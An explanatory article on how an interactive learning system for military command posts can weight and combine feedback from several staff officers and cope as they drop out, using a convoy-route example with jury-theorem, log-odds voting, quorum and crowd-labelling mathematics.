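# Combining feedback from many human operators, and coping when only one or a few are available

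## What does it mean to cope with many human operators and with only one?

In interactive machine learning, people steer a computer system while it learns or works, by instructing it, showing it what to do, correcting it or judging its output. An operator is anyone who gives such a system feedback or makes decisions with its help; researchers also use the terms teacher, trainer, adviser, annotator and expert. Many interactive methods assume a single operator, but a headquarters staff or a ship's crew has several, with different knowledge and ranks, and the number available can change in minutes. A system that serves such a group has to combine many people's feedback into one decision or one training signal, and stay useful when most of them are unavailable.

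In *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*, Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024) present learning from varying numbers of operators as an open research problem. Nine of the ten authors work at the US Army Research Laboratory, and the paper sets out a research programme without experiments of its own. They call for algorithms that can integrate feedback from many people with different roles and expertise, and that can also adapt in real time "if suddenly only two humans are available" and the others' expertise is lost. They also include the case where only one person is available.

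Having fewer operators can cause two different problems. Going from five people to two makes the answers noisier, because fewer people are there to catch a mistake. Losing the only engineer may leave a question that nobody else on the staff can answer, however many people remain. The authors group this problem with other kinds of scaling, such as shorter deadlines and changing hierarchies, and say this area is perhaps the hardest part of their programme to carry out.

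### Command posts, and how they empty

U.S. Army doctrine, as described in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, defines command and control as "the exercise of authority and direction by a properly designated ..." over the forces assigned to a mission. The commander decides and gives orders, then watches what happens and adjusts. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025) point out in *"New" Challenges for Future C2* that commanders depend heavily on a staff to process information, analyse it and make recommendations. The software the laboratory has in mind would draft many candidate plans, which the Army calls courses of action, and the staff would correct and choose among them.

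Operators drop out for several reasons. Officers rotate to new postings, and their successors bring different habits and knowledge. Communications also fail. Military writers describe them as denied, degraded, intermittent or limited, which covers everything from enemy jamming to a radio that works one minute in ten. Because the Army expects to scatter its command posts, an operator may be awake and well informed but out of reach. The 2025 paper describes two historical examples. At the Battle of Nasiriyah in 2003, communication between Marine units, ground forces and air support broke down, and an American A-10 aircraft attacked a Marine unit by mistake. At Goose Green in 1982, the British battalion commander died during the fighting.

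A staff may also be small by design. The same paper predicts that AI will reduce the number of people needed for command and control, and argues that a smaller group makes it easier to trace who controlled what. That may be right, but a smaller group also has less overlap in what its members know, so each absence is more likely to remove the only person with a given skill.

### What earlier methods take for granted

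The 2024 paper found little existing work that met its requirement. It reports that most methods for learning from people either learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. Crowdsourcing methods do distinguish contributors by bias and reliability, but many assume that all the human data is collected before learning begins. Some need every person to label every query (a question the system puts to people). Others handle only isolated questions, not sequences of decisions in which an early choice changes later ones.

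These assumptions fail in different ways as staff leave. A method that learns once from a finished archive cannot account for later departures. A method that needs an answer from everybody cannot proceed once anyone is missing. Pooling everyone together is perhaps the worst of the three, because the system keeps no record of whose knowledge has gone and treats the loss of the only engineer like the loss of any other contributor.

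The paper's open problems also include combining several kinds of feedback from different people, handling operators who come and go, deciding when to learn from conflicting answers, and making sure that critical information gets through when only a minority holds it.

The list is a little harsh as a survey of the field in early 2024. A year earlier, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, had described a method that keeps a separate estimate of quality for each operator and chooses whom to ask each question. It doesn't need a finished archive or an answer from everybody. But it assumes that each operator's quality is known in advance and that every operator stays reachable, so the central difficulty remains. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of how language models learn from people's judgements,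 note that the standard model still assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism.

### Feedback, reward models and the chance of a right answer

Feedback is any human input that changes what the system does or learns. For a system that plans routes, an operator might:

- give an instruction ("keep off the coast road");
- demonstrate, by drawing a whole route for the system to imitate;
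- correct the system's route, by moving one leg of it;
- rate a proposed route on a scale;
- compare two routes and pick one.

Forms of feedback differ in how much information they give the system and how much of the operator's time they take. A demonstration provides a lot of detail, but someone must be free to produce it, while a choice between two options may take a few seconds. The 2024 paper suggests that a system should adapt here too, asking for detailed feedback when the operator has time and for a simple choice otherwise. If only one overworked operator is left, a simple choice may be all the system can get.

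Comparisons also have the best-developed mathematics. The system uses them to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores each option by how much people would approve of it. The system is given only people's picks, and it adjusts the scores until those picks become as probable as possible. As Liu and colleagues explain, comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, because adding ten points to every option leaves every predicted choice the same.

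To get from scores to choices, the system needs a model of the person. The usual one assumes that people tend towards the better option but sometimes miss, and miss more often when the options are close. Barnett and colleagues give each operator a rationality parameter, β (beta), and write the probability of picking option A over option B in a form equivalent to this:

P(picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [R(A) − R(B)]))

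R(A) and R(B) are the rewards of the two options. An operator with β = 0 picks at random, and one with a large enough β picks the better option almost every time. When the rewards differ by 1, an operator with β = 1 picks the better option 73% of the time, and one with β = 3 picks it 95% of the time. When the rewards differ by only 0.2, even the operator with β = 3 picks it only about 65% of the time.

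An operator's reliability, the probability p that they answer a question of a given kind correctly, depends on the question as well as the person. The log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1−p)), equal β times the reward gap. When operators' errors are independent, these log-odds are also the best weight for that person's vote.

β has no natural scale, since doubling everyone's β and halving all the rewards leaves every choice as probable as before, so it has to be anchored to something. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that a small amount of calibration feedback can do this. The researchers tell a person what the reward is, watch how well the person pursues it, and estimate β from the result. The same paper finds that β strongly affects which type of feedback is most informative, so a system with a wrong value may request the wrong type of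 feedback as well as misinterpret what it receives.

Using one number per person is also crude. Liu and colleagues object that a fixed β cannot represent someone who is highly reliable on some questions and poor on others. Most specialists are like this. There is no reason to expect an engineer's β for questions about bridges to match their β for questions about enemy intentions.

### Five officers and two routes

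In an invented example, a supply convoy must leave tonight by one of two routes. Route A is short and crosses an old bridge. Route B is longer and runs through a valley where patrols have reported movement. One route is better, but beforehand both are equally likely to be the better one. Each of five staff members picks a route.

| Operator | Reliability p | Equivalent β if the reward gap is 1 |
|---|---|---|
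| Intelligence officer | 0.9 | 2.20 |
| Engineer | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Logistics officer | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| First watch officer | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Second watch officer | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Then people leave one by one. If the intelligence officer is the last one left, the system can still be right nine times in ten by following that officer. If the last one left is a watch officer, the best the system can do from human answers alone is six times in ten, only a little better than a coin toss. One person is present in both cases, so the system needs to track who is present, not just how many people are.

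The example starts by assuming that errors are independent, so that, given which route is better, one officer's mistake does not make another's more likely. Real officers' errors may well not be independent, and the software itself can be the cause. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviews research in which people who oversee an automated adviser become more likely to make the same error when its recommendation is wrong. If all five officers see the system's preferred route before they answer, five matching answers may be much weaker evidence than five independent ones.

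### Why the officers disagree

Suppose three officers name Route A and two name Route B. The simplest explanation is that they all want the same thing and have seen the same reports, but two or three of them have misjudged. The β formula describes this case, and extra people help because scattered mistakes tend to cancel out.

The officers may also have different information. Perhaps only the engineer has read an inspection report on the bridge. The three votes for Route A are then weak evidence against the engineer's informed vote for Route B, and averaging the votes would hide the most important fact. The system should show the others the report, or at least find out why the engineer dissents. When the engineer leaves, this information is lost unless somebody has recorded it, and reweighting the remaining four officers' votes can't recover it.

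Operators may also disagree because they want different things. The logistics officer wants the supplies to arrive by dawn, while the intelligence officer wants to keep the drivers out of an ambush. Both may be right about the facts. Their reliability is then hard to measure, because there is no single right answer to score them against until someone has decided how much delay a given reduction in danger is worth. Liu and colleagues point out that, for reward models in general, someone has to decide before fitting a richer model whether the target is an average of people's preferences, the preferences of a subgroup, or something else. In a headquarters that decision is a matter of authority, so the operators' opinions do not count equally if one of them has the right to settle the question.

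Votes alone do not show which of these explanations applies. A system that assumes every disagreement is an error will score both the well-informed engineer who disagrees with the majority and the officer whose job is to press a different concern as unreliable.

### What "robust" can reasonably demand

Madison and colleagues ask for robustness in their 2024 paper but don't define it formally. It is fairer to compare a system with the best that anyone could do with the operators who remain than to require its performance to stay level. If a watch officer is the only source of information left, no algorithm can lift the accuracy above 0.6, so a system that drops to 0.6 has lost nothing avoidable. A system that falls to 0.5 because it was waiting for the intelligence officer and guessed has lost 0.1 that it could have kept.

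When accuracy falls, the system's stated confidence has to fall too. The usual test is calibration: of all the recommendations labelled "85% sure", about 85% should prove right. When staffing changes, a system can pass this test overall and still mislead people when its recommendations are least accurate. For example, a system might follow the intelligence officer in five decisions out of six and a lone watch officer in the sixth, and print "85%" every time. It is right 85% of the time overall, so it looks perfectly calibrated, but whenever the watch officer is alone it overstates the chance of being right by 25 percentage points. Calibration therefore has to be checked separately for each combination of operators who might be available, which takes far more test data than a single overall check.

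It must also stay clear who may decide, and this does not depend on how reliable each person is. The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026) names authority and responsibility as the key elements of command. When a commander dies, is disabled or is absent, the senior regularly assigned soldier assumes command. Between officers of the same grade, the one with the earlier date of rank is senior. Civilians other than the President may not exercise command, however good their judgement.

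Suppose the commander is gone and only the engineer and the logistics officer remain. The logistics officer is senior and takes command, but the two disagree about the route. Given the reliabilities in the table, the engineer's choice has about a 63% probability of being the better one. The system should show that figure and leave the choice to the logistics officer, who may have reasons that the system has no information about. It should not silently let the engineer overrule the logistics officer because the engineer is more reliable.

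Having an authorised person present is still not enough. Madison and colleagues (2025) discuss a common principle of meaningful human control, which holds that pressing a button because a computer prompts it, without understanding the situation, does not count as control. A lone watch officer who approves a route with no engineer to ask about the bridge could satisfy every rule of succession and still not meet this principle.

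## How should judgements be combined when each person's reliability is known?

For a question with two possible answers, there is a provably best way to combine votes if the system knows each person's reliability and their errors are independent. In practice, the system has to estimate reliability, which is itself hard, and errors are often not independent. The ideal case is still useful because it gives the highest accuracy that any aggregation rule (a procedure that turns several people's answers into one) can get from the people who remain.

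### Condorcet's jury theorem

The oldest result concerns a simple majority, in which every vote counts the same. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published it in 1785. An odd number N of people vote between two options, one of which is correct, and each person is right with the same probability p. The chance that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(N,h) × p^h × (1−p)^(N−h), summed from h = (N+1)/2 to N,

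where C(N,h) is the number of ways to pick h people out of N. If p is above one half, this chance rises towards certainty as N grows. Three people with p = 0.6 are right 64.8% of the time, five are right 68.3% of the time and twenty-five 84.6%. If p is below one half, adding people makes the majority worse: five people with p = 0.4 are right only 31.7% of the time.

*Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) lists the theorem's conditions: one of the two options is objectively correct, the voters share the same interests, they are equally competent and better than chance, each has independent private information, and each votes sincerely. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) adds that everyone must pick exactly one option. A military staff breaks several of these conditions, and unequal reliability is the easiest problem to fix.

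### Log-odds weights from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence, determines how much each vote should count. In the convoy example, the two routes are equally likely to be better at the start, so the odds on Route A are 1 to 1. An officer with reliability p names Route A with probability p if A is better, and with probability 1−p if B is better. A vote for A therefore multiplies the odds on A by p/(1−p), and a vote for B divides them by the same factor. Because the officers' errors are independent, the system can apply their factors one after another.

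The factors are 9 for the intelligence officer, 4 for the engineer, 2.33 for the logistics officer and 1.5 for each watch officer. Suppose the intelligence officer and the engineer name Route A and the other three name Route B. The odds on A are (9 × 4) / (2.33 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 6.9 to 1. This is a probability of 87%, so the system should choose Route A even though the majority named Route B.

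Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each vote gets the log-odds weight ln(p/(1−p)), and the system picks the option with the larger total. The five weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85, 0.41 and 0.41. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, so the system should count their vote as evidence for the other option.

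Nitzan and Paroush published this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, credit a 1979 proof by Shapley. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short argument for why no other rule is more accurate. For any set of votes, either the people who named A are right and the rest are wrong, or the reverse. An aggregation rule must choose between these two possibilities, and the log-odds rule always chooses the more probable one. A rule that ever chooses the less probable one is less accurate on that set of votes and no more accurate on any other.

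The same method works when the starting odds are unequal, and each person's weight stays the same. If earlier reports make Route A three times as likely as Route B, A starts ahead by ln 3 = 1.10. A vote for B from the logistics officer alone (0.85) would not overturn that lead, but one from the engineer alone (1.39) would.

Shapley and Grofman stress that a person's weight depends only on that person's reliability, not on the size of the group or who else is in it. In *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025) conclude that the rule therefore stays optimal when someone leaves, without any reweighting. The system drops the missing vote and adds up the rest.

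But how often a given weight decides the outcome does change. The intelligence officer can outweigh the engineer whenever the other three don't take sides. Once the intelligence officer has left, the engineer prevails unless the other three all take the opposite side.

### The convoy staff as it shrinks

The table gives the chance of choosing the better route with different officers present. A coin toss settles ties.

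| Officers present | Simple majority | Weighted vote | Most reliable officer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 87.1% | 91.2% | 90% |
| All but the two watch officers | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90% |
| All but the intelligence officer | 75.4% | 81.2% | 80% |
| Logistics officer and both watch officers | 69.6% | 70% | 70% |
| Intelligence officer and engineer | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Two watch officers | 60% | 60% | 60% |

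The three specialists (the intelligence officer, engineer and logistics officer) are all right with probability 0.504, exactly two are right with probability 0.398, and exactly one is right with probability 0.092. At least one watch officer is right with probability 0.84, and both are right with probability 0.36. A simple majority of the full staff is therefore right with probability 0.504 + 0.398 × 0.84 + 0.092 × 0.36 = 0.871.

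The intelligence officer is right with probability 0.9. When that officer is right, the weighted vote is correct if the engineer or the logistics officer is also right (0.94), or if both are wrong but the two watch officers are right (0.06 × 0.36), for a total of 0.9616. When the intelligence officer is wrong, the vote is correct only if the engineer, the logistics officer and at least one watch officer are all right, which has probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.4704. Overall, the weighted vote is correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9616 + 0.1 × 0.4704 = 0.912. Without the intelligence officer, a similar calculation, split by whether the engineer is right or wrong, gives 0.8 × 0.952 + 0.2 × 0.252 = 0.812.

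With equal votes, the staff of five is less accurate than its best member alone, and removing the two watch officers makes it more accurate. *Are Two Better than One?*, by Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, shows that adding two people to an odd-sized group always improves a simple majority vote if their combined log-odds weight exceeds the largest individual weight already in the group. In a group where everyone has a reliability of 0.7, two newcomers with 0.6 and 0.65 pass that test and improve the vote, although they lower the average reliability. The watch officers fail it because their combined weight is 0.81, while the intelligence officer's alone is 2.20.

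With proper weights, an extra honest vote can't lower accuracy, but it may not raise it much. Losing both watch officers lowers accuracy by one percentage point, while losing the intelligence officer lowers it by ten. Berend and Kontorovich measure a group's strength by adding up (p − ½) × weight over its members, and they prove that the chance of error is small if and only if this sum is large. Their bounds are too loose to predict the accuracy of a staff of five, but the sum shows how unevenly the strength is spread. The intelligence officer supplies 57% of it, and the two watch officers together supply about 5%.

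Less reliable people matter most when the best ones disagree. Shapley and Grofman work through a group with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best member alone is right 90% of the time, a simple majority 87.7% and the weighted vote 92.7%. The weights amount to letting the two best decide when they agree and letting the other three break the tie when they don't. (The logarithms that the paper prints as "ln" are in fact to base 10. This is harmless, since only the ratios between weights count.)

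The weights don't have to be exact. With five people, there are only seven different weighted majority rules, ignoring who holds which weight, so small errors in the weights often leave the outcome of every possible vote unchanged. Abramowitz and colleagues give an example of five people with reliabilities of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, where the best rule is to always follow the last person. Even when a poor judge of the others' ability sets the weights, and sets them all much too low, the group's accuracy is 89.8%, compared with 90% for the best rule and 82% for a simple majority.

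They also simulated groups whose members had random reliabilities between one half and one. With one imperfect judge setting the weights, groups of five were right 93.6% of the time on average, groups of four 91.3%, groups of three 88.0%, pairs 83.1% and single people 75.0%. Accuracy fell more with each person removed, from about two points for the fifth person to eight for the second.

### Two people left

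That average gain from a second person comes entirely from picking the more reliable of the two. Once the system knows who that is, the other person's judgements add no accuracy.

To prove this, let the two reliabilities be p₁ and p₂, with p₁ ≥ p₂ > ½. If the two people agree, the best choice is their shared answer. If they disagree, the odds in favour of the more reliable person's answer are p₁/(1−p₁) divided by p₂/(1−p₂), which is at least 1. In both cases the system chooses the more reliable person's answer, so its accuracy is p₁. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan show that treating the two as equals and tossing a coin when they disagree gives a lower accuracy of (p₁+p₂)/2, or 85% for the intelligence officer and the engineer.

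The engineer's vote is still useful for estimating how far to trust the answer. These two officers agree 74% of the time, and when they do they are right with probability 0.72/0.74, about 97%. In the other 26% of cases the intelligence officer is right with probability 0.18/0.26, about 69%. The average accuracy is still 90%, but the system can now flag the decisions that are more likely to be wrong. This helps a great deal if the convoy can wait an hour or send a scout, but not if it has to leave at once.

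The result is worse for the two watch officers. They agree 52% of the time, and when they agree, they are right 69% of the time. When they disagree, their answers add no information.

The result applies to bare votes on one kind of question. Suppose half the questions concern bridges, where the engineer's reliability is 0.9 and the intelligence officer's is 0.6, and half concern the enemy, where the figures are reversed. Either officer alone is right 75% of the time. The system can reach 90% by following the engineer on bridges and the intelligence officer on the enemy. Two people can also do better by exchanging evidence, which a count of votes ignores.

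In a larger group, too, the split of the votes affects how confident we should be in the majority. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time. The majority has a 93.8% chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but 84.5% after an 8–6 split. When advisers are equally reliable, opposing votes cancel and only the margin matters, so two who agree provide as much evidence as fourteen who split 8–6.

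Sasahara and colleagues also show that visible dissent, meaning at least two votes on each side, is normal even among excellent advisers. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, yet the group is visibly divided in about 61% of cases. For advisers below 80% accuracy, a large enough panel is divided at least as often as its majority is right. At 60% accuracy, six advisers are enough. These results are purely theoretical, and the paper leaves open how people react to such splits, but they suggest that a commander shouldn't assume a divided staff is dysfunctional.

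### When people make the same mistakes

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) calls independence perhaps the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to relax and arguably the most consequential. Officers who read the same report or look at the same map tend to make the same mistakes.

The damage is easiest to calculate for averages. Suppose n people each estimate the convoy's travel time. Their errors all have the same variance (the average squared error, if nobody is biased), and the errors of any two people have correlation r. The variance of the average is then one person's variance multiplied by (1+(n−1)r)/n. For independent people the multiplier would be 1/n. So n correlated people are worth only

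n / (1 + (n−1)r)

independent ones, the formula for equivalent experts that *Why Are Experts Correlated?* sets out. Fifteen people whose errors correlate at 0.3 are worth 15/5.2, or about 2.9. Five are worth 2.3 and two are worth 1.5. However many people join, the effective number never passes 1/r, which here is 3.3. If a staff's errors correlate this strongly, going from fifteen people to five loses much less than the headcount suggests, because most of the fifteen were adding very little.

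With averaging, the effective number never falls below one, but a majority vote can be less accurate than a single member. Suppose half of all questions are easy and everyone gets them right, while the other half are misleading and each person gets them right only 40% of the time. Each person is then right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on just 31.7% of the misleading questions, which lowers the group's overall accuracy to 65.9%, and a very large group's would fall to 50%. *Bridging Dependence* and *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* both warn of such reversals. Lundberg (2017) notes that the theorem still holds if the average correlation shrinks to zero as the group grows, but this is little help to five people in one command post.

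Shared errors mislead most when everyone agrees. If the convoy staff's errors are independent, a unanimous vote is right 99.5% of the time. If instead a recommendation on the screen sways all five officers in one case in ten, and that recommendation is wrong one time in five, a unanimous vote is right only about 92% of the time. The two situations can't be told apart from the votes alone.

To fix this, Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting people into blocs that share sources, finding the best rule inside each bloc, and then giving each bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one voter. This works well if the blocs are nearly independent, but people no longer have fixed personal weights. If the two watch officers sit at the same screen and always give the same answer, they should get a combined weight of 0.41, not 0.81. If one leaves, the other should still get 0.41. To set these weights correctly,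 the system must know who shares sources and update the blocs as people come and go.

### Quorums

Some actions need permission as well as a good answer. A quorum is the minimum number of people who must take part or agree before the system may act. Suppose three of five officers must approve, and each can be reached independently with probability 0.8. About 5.8% of the time, fewer than three can be reached, so the system cannot act even if all five would have approved. If the probability of reaching each officer falls to 0.5, the system cannot act 50% of the time.

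Computer scientists have studied the same problem for groups of servers. In *Optimal availability quorum systems*, Amir and Wool (1998) show that when members are equally likely to fail, and fail less than half the time, requiring a majority gives the highest availability. When every member fails more than half the time, it is best to depend on a single "king", chosen from the least unreliable members. If each officer can be reached 40% of the time, at least three out of five can be reached only 32% of the time, so a single named approver is available more often. If some members are easier to reach than others, the best weight for each is again the log-odds, in this case of being reachable.

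These results assume a safety condition, which is that any two quorums share at least one member. A quorum of three out of five officers meets this condition, but a quorum of two does not. If each officer is reachable with probability 0.8, a quorum of two would be unreachable less than 1% of the time, but two pairs of officers who had lost contact with each other could approve different routes for the same convoy.

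Quorums are hard to set for a small staff. The blog post *Adding machines can decrease availability of a distributed system* (2015) points out that a majority of two means both. If each of two officers can be reached 80% of the time, independently of the other, both can be reached only 64% of the time, so a two-person rule blocks action more often than a one-person rule. A fixed quorum of three blocks all action once only two people are left, while requiring a majority of whoever can be reached lets the last officer act alone. Jamming can also cut off everyone at once. If it does so 10% of the time, even a quorum of one will be unavailable at least 10% of the time.

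### Mistaken and hostile members

Requiring a quorum can prevent action, but it can also block a bad plan. Suppose each honest officer independently approves a bad plan by mistake 20% of the time. If three of five must approve and all five are honest and reachable, the bad plan passes 5.8% of the time. If one of the five is hostile and always approves it, only two of the other four have to approve it by mistake, and it passes 18% of the time. If the hostile officer's approval is the only one that counts, it always passes.

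Log-odds weights give the most influence to the person with the best record, so they increase the damage if that person is compromised. If the intelligence officer has been deceived or turned and now always names the worse route, the accuracy of the weighted vote of all five falls from 91.2% to 47%, while that of the simple majority falls only from 87.1% to 61%. Equal votes limit the damage but are less accurate when the officer is reliable, so the weighted vote is still the better choice unless the chance that the officer is compromised is above about 23%.

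Another defence is to discard the most extreme reports. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study a group of equally accurate experts. Up to k of them are hostile, and these know the right answer, see the others' reports and coordinate. The system drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. If three officers name Route A, two name Route B and k is 1, it removes one vote from each side and forecasts a two-thirds chance that A is better. Guo and Kong prove that this rule gives the best worst-case guarantee when the hostile share is small enough and the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the truth. They tested their rules on image classifiers, not on people.

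In their analysis, the extra loss from hostile members depends on their share of the group, γ (gamma), not on the group's size. The bound on that loss grows like γ/(1−2γ). This expression is 0.33 when one member in five is hostile, 0.5 for one in four, and 1 for one in three, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. A single hostile member can therefore cause more loss as honest members leave.

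Trimming also has a drawback when the staff are honest. If four officers name Route A and only the engineer names Route B, the rule discards the engineer's vote and forecasts A with complete certainty, even if only the engineer has read the inspection report. When only two people are left, the rule removes both votes and leaves nothing to average.

When only one person is left, no aggregation rule can help, because the system receives a single answer, "Route B", which looks the same whether an honest officer or a hostile one sends it. Following the answer lets a hostile officer control the outcome, while ignoring it wastes what an honest officer knows. Following it only some of the time reduces one loss but increases the other. If the system follows the intelligence officer half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, it is right 70% of the time with an honest officer and 25% of the time with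 one who always names the worse route.

Protection then has to come from evidence that the last person doesn't control. If reports before the vote made Route A three times as likely as Route B, their weight of 1.10 would exceed the 0.41 given to a lone watch officer's vote for Route B. It would not exceed the 2.20 given to the intelligence officer's vote, so the officer trusted most because of a good record is also the hardest to check.

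## How can a system learn who is reliable without an answer key?

To set log-odds weights, a system needs to know how reliable each operator is, and a headquarters rarely has the records to show this. If the convoy takes Route A and arrives safely, nobody learns whether Route B would have been better. But people who are usually right tend to agree with one another, while people who guess agree with others only by chance. A system can therefore estimate reliability from agreement alone, provided that enough people answer the same questions and make their mistakes independently.

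### The Dawid-Skene loop

The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979, and *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) still uses it as a baseline. Their model gives each person a confusion matrix, a table showing how often the person gives each possible answer for each true answer. This is more detailed than a single reliability score. Suppose a cautious watch officer reports a patrol 95% of the time when there is one in the valley, and 40% of the time when there is none. The officer's report of "patrol" multiplies the odds of a patrol by only 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, while a report of "no patrol" divides them by 0.60/0.05, or 12.

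At the start the system knows neither the right answers nor the matrices, but either would be easy to work out from the other. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm alternates between them:

1. Guess the answers, usually by majority vote.
2. Score the people, by comparing their answers with the guesses and filling in their matrices.
3. Guess the answers again, using Bayes' rule to weigh each vote by the voter's matrix and to allow for how common each answer is. This gives a probability for each answer.
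4. Score the people again, using those probabilities as partial credit, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

In a simple example of the loop, the intelligence officer, the engineer and the logistics officer have reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the system doesn't know these figures. Each person is equally reliable whichever of the two answers is correct, and each answer is correct equally often. Out of 100 questions, the three will on average agree on 51. The other two will outvote the intelligence officer on 11, the engineer on 15 and the logistics officer on 23. Scoring each person against the majority therefore gives 0.89, 0.85 and 0.77. The scores for the engineer and the logistics officer are too high because each person's own vote counts towards the majority.

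The system then estimates the answers again. When the other two outvote the intelligence officer, the odds on their answer are only about 2.3 to 1, so the officer gets 30% credit for each of those 11 questions. The new scores are 0.88, 0.82 and 0.72, and further rounds bring them closer to the true values of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70.

Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the loop can still settle on a poor solution that no small change improves. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) warn in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* that this often happens and that starting from a majority vote can cause it.

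The benefit of the extra detail depends on who is voting. In *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), simulated annotators cast three, five or seven votes on each item. Dawid-Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than a majority vote, and four to seven points more often than a rule with one weight per person. Without hostile annotators, its advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 points. The simulated votes were independent, so the test satisfied the method's main assumption. The paper still supports using a single visible weight per person where an organisation has to audit its decisions, as a military staff may well have to.

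### Reliability from covariances

Parisi and colleagues offer a different method that needs no first guess. They code each vote as +1 or −1. The covariance of two people's votes is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. If the two answers are equally common and each person is equally accurate on both, the averages are zero, and the covariance is the share of questions on which the two people agree minus the share on which they disagree.

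With independent errors, two people agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1−p₁)(1−p₂). Subtracting the probability that they disagree gives

covariance = (2p₁ − 1) × (2p₂ − 1).

The value 2p−1 is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. Suppose the system measures a covariance of 0.48 between the intelligence officer and the engineer, 0.32 between the intelligence officer and the logistics officer, and 0.24 between the engineer and the logistics officer. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels everyone except the intelligence officer, whose value is

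√(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8.

A value of 0.8 means a reliability of 0.9. The same step gives 0.6 for the engineer and 0.4 for the logistics officer, so their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7.

The values −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 are a second solution because they have the same products. They correspond to three people who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. Votes alone can't rule this solution out, so Parisi and colleagues assume that most people are better than chance. The Dawid-Skene loop has the same ambiguity, and starting it from a majority vote makes the same assumption implicitly.

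With more people, the system puts all the covariances into a square table and computes its leading eigenvector, a list of one number per person whose pairwise products best reproduce the table. This step gives the "spectral method" its name. The numbers are proportional to the values 2p−1, and the method uses them as voting weights, as an approximation to the log-odds. For the convoy staff, these weights and the log-odds weights pick the same route for every combination of votes. Crowd-PrefRL, a method for training agents on a crowd's choices, uses the spectral method to weight its contributors.

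If one answer is much more common than the other, all the covariances shrink by the same factor. A system that assumes an even split would still rank people in the same order, but it would misjudge how accurate they are. If 80% of questions have the same answer, for example, it would estimate the intelligence officer's accuracy at 0.82.

The method also needs a lot of questions. According to Parisi and colleagues' variance formula, 100 shared questions leave a typical error of about 0.1 in each covariance. If the 0.24 above came out as 0.14, the intelligence officer's value would be 1.05, which implies a reliability above 100% and is therefore impossible. With 10,000 questions, a typical error in that covariance changes the estimated reliability by only about one percentage point. A staff that faces ten shared questions a day would need almost three years to reach 10,000.

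Parisi and colleagues' own tests were larger. They simulated 100 classifiers (programs that sort cases into types) answering 600 questions, and the best one ranked first at least 80% of the time. On 17 real datasets, they combined 33 machine-learning programs, not people. They also note that the spectral weights may do badly when one member is much better than all the others, which is quite likely on a small staff.

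### Three people at least

With only two people, there is one covariance but two unknown reliabilities. A product of 0.48 fits reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, but it fits 1.0 and 0.74, or about 0.85 each, just as well. Asking more questions doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of 0.48 more precise. The third person must also be better than chance, because someone who guesses has zero covariance with everybody and so offers no point of comparison.

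A system can still learn a little from only two people's answers. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) works out every set of scores that is logically consistent with a group's answers, without assuming that the members' errors are independent. If two officers disagree on 26% of questions with two possible answers, one of them is wrong each time, so they can't both be more than 87% accurate. The system can therefore raise an alarm if both are supposed to be 95% accurate, but it can't tell which of them to follow.

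So the system has to learn each person's reliability while at least three people are present, or from outcomes and test questions with known answers, and then use those estimates when fewer people are available. Known answers are far more efficient. With a hundred of them, the system can measure the intelligence officer's reliability with a typical error of three percentage points, even if the officer is alone. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid-Skene with only two raters, both language models, and used 400 answers from human annotators to set the starting values.

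The system should start estimating each officer's reliability while all five are still on staff, because starting when only two remain is too late. It can then keep using those estimates as people leave. It should store the counts of right and wrong answers as well as the percentage, since 9 out of 10 and 900 out of 1,000 are both 90% but deserve different degrees of trust.

### Newcomers with short records

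A replacement officer answers three of five test questions correctly. The raw score is 0.60, but five answers are weak evidence. If earlier holders of the post were right about 80% of the time, the newcomer's true accuracy is probably above 0.60. Shrinkage moves the estimate towards the group average, and moves it further when the record is shorter.

The usual tool is a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. A Beta(8,2) prior treats the newcomer as though they had already given eight right answers and two wrong ones. Adding the real record gives

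(8 + 3) / (10 + 5) = 0.73.

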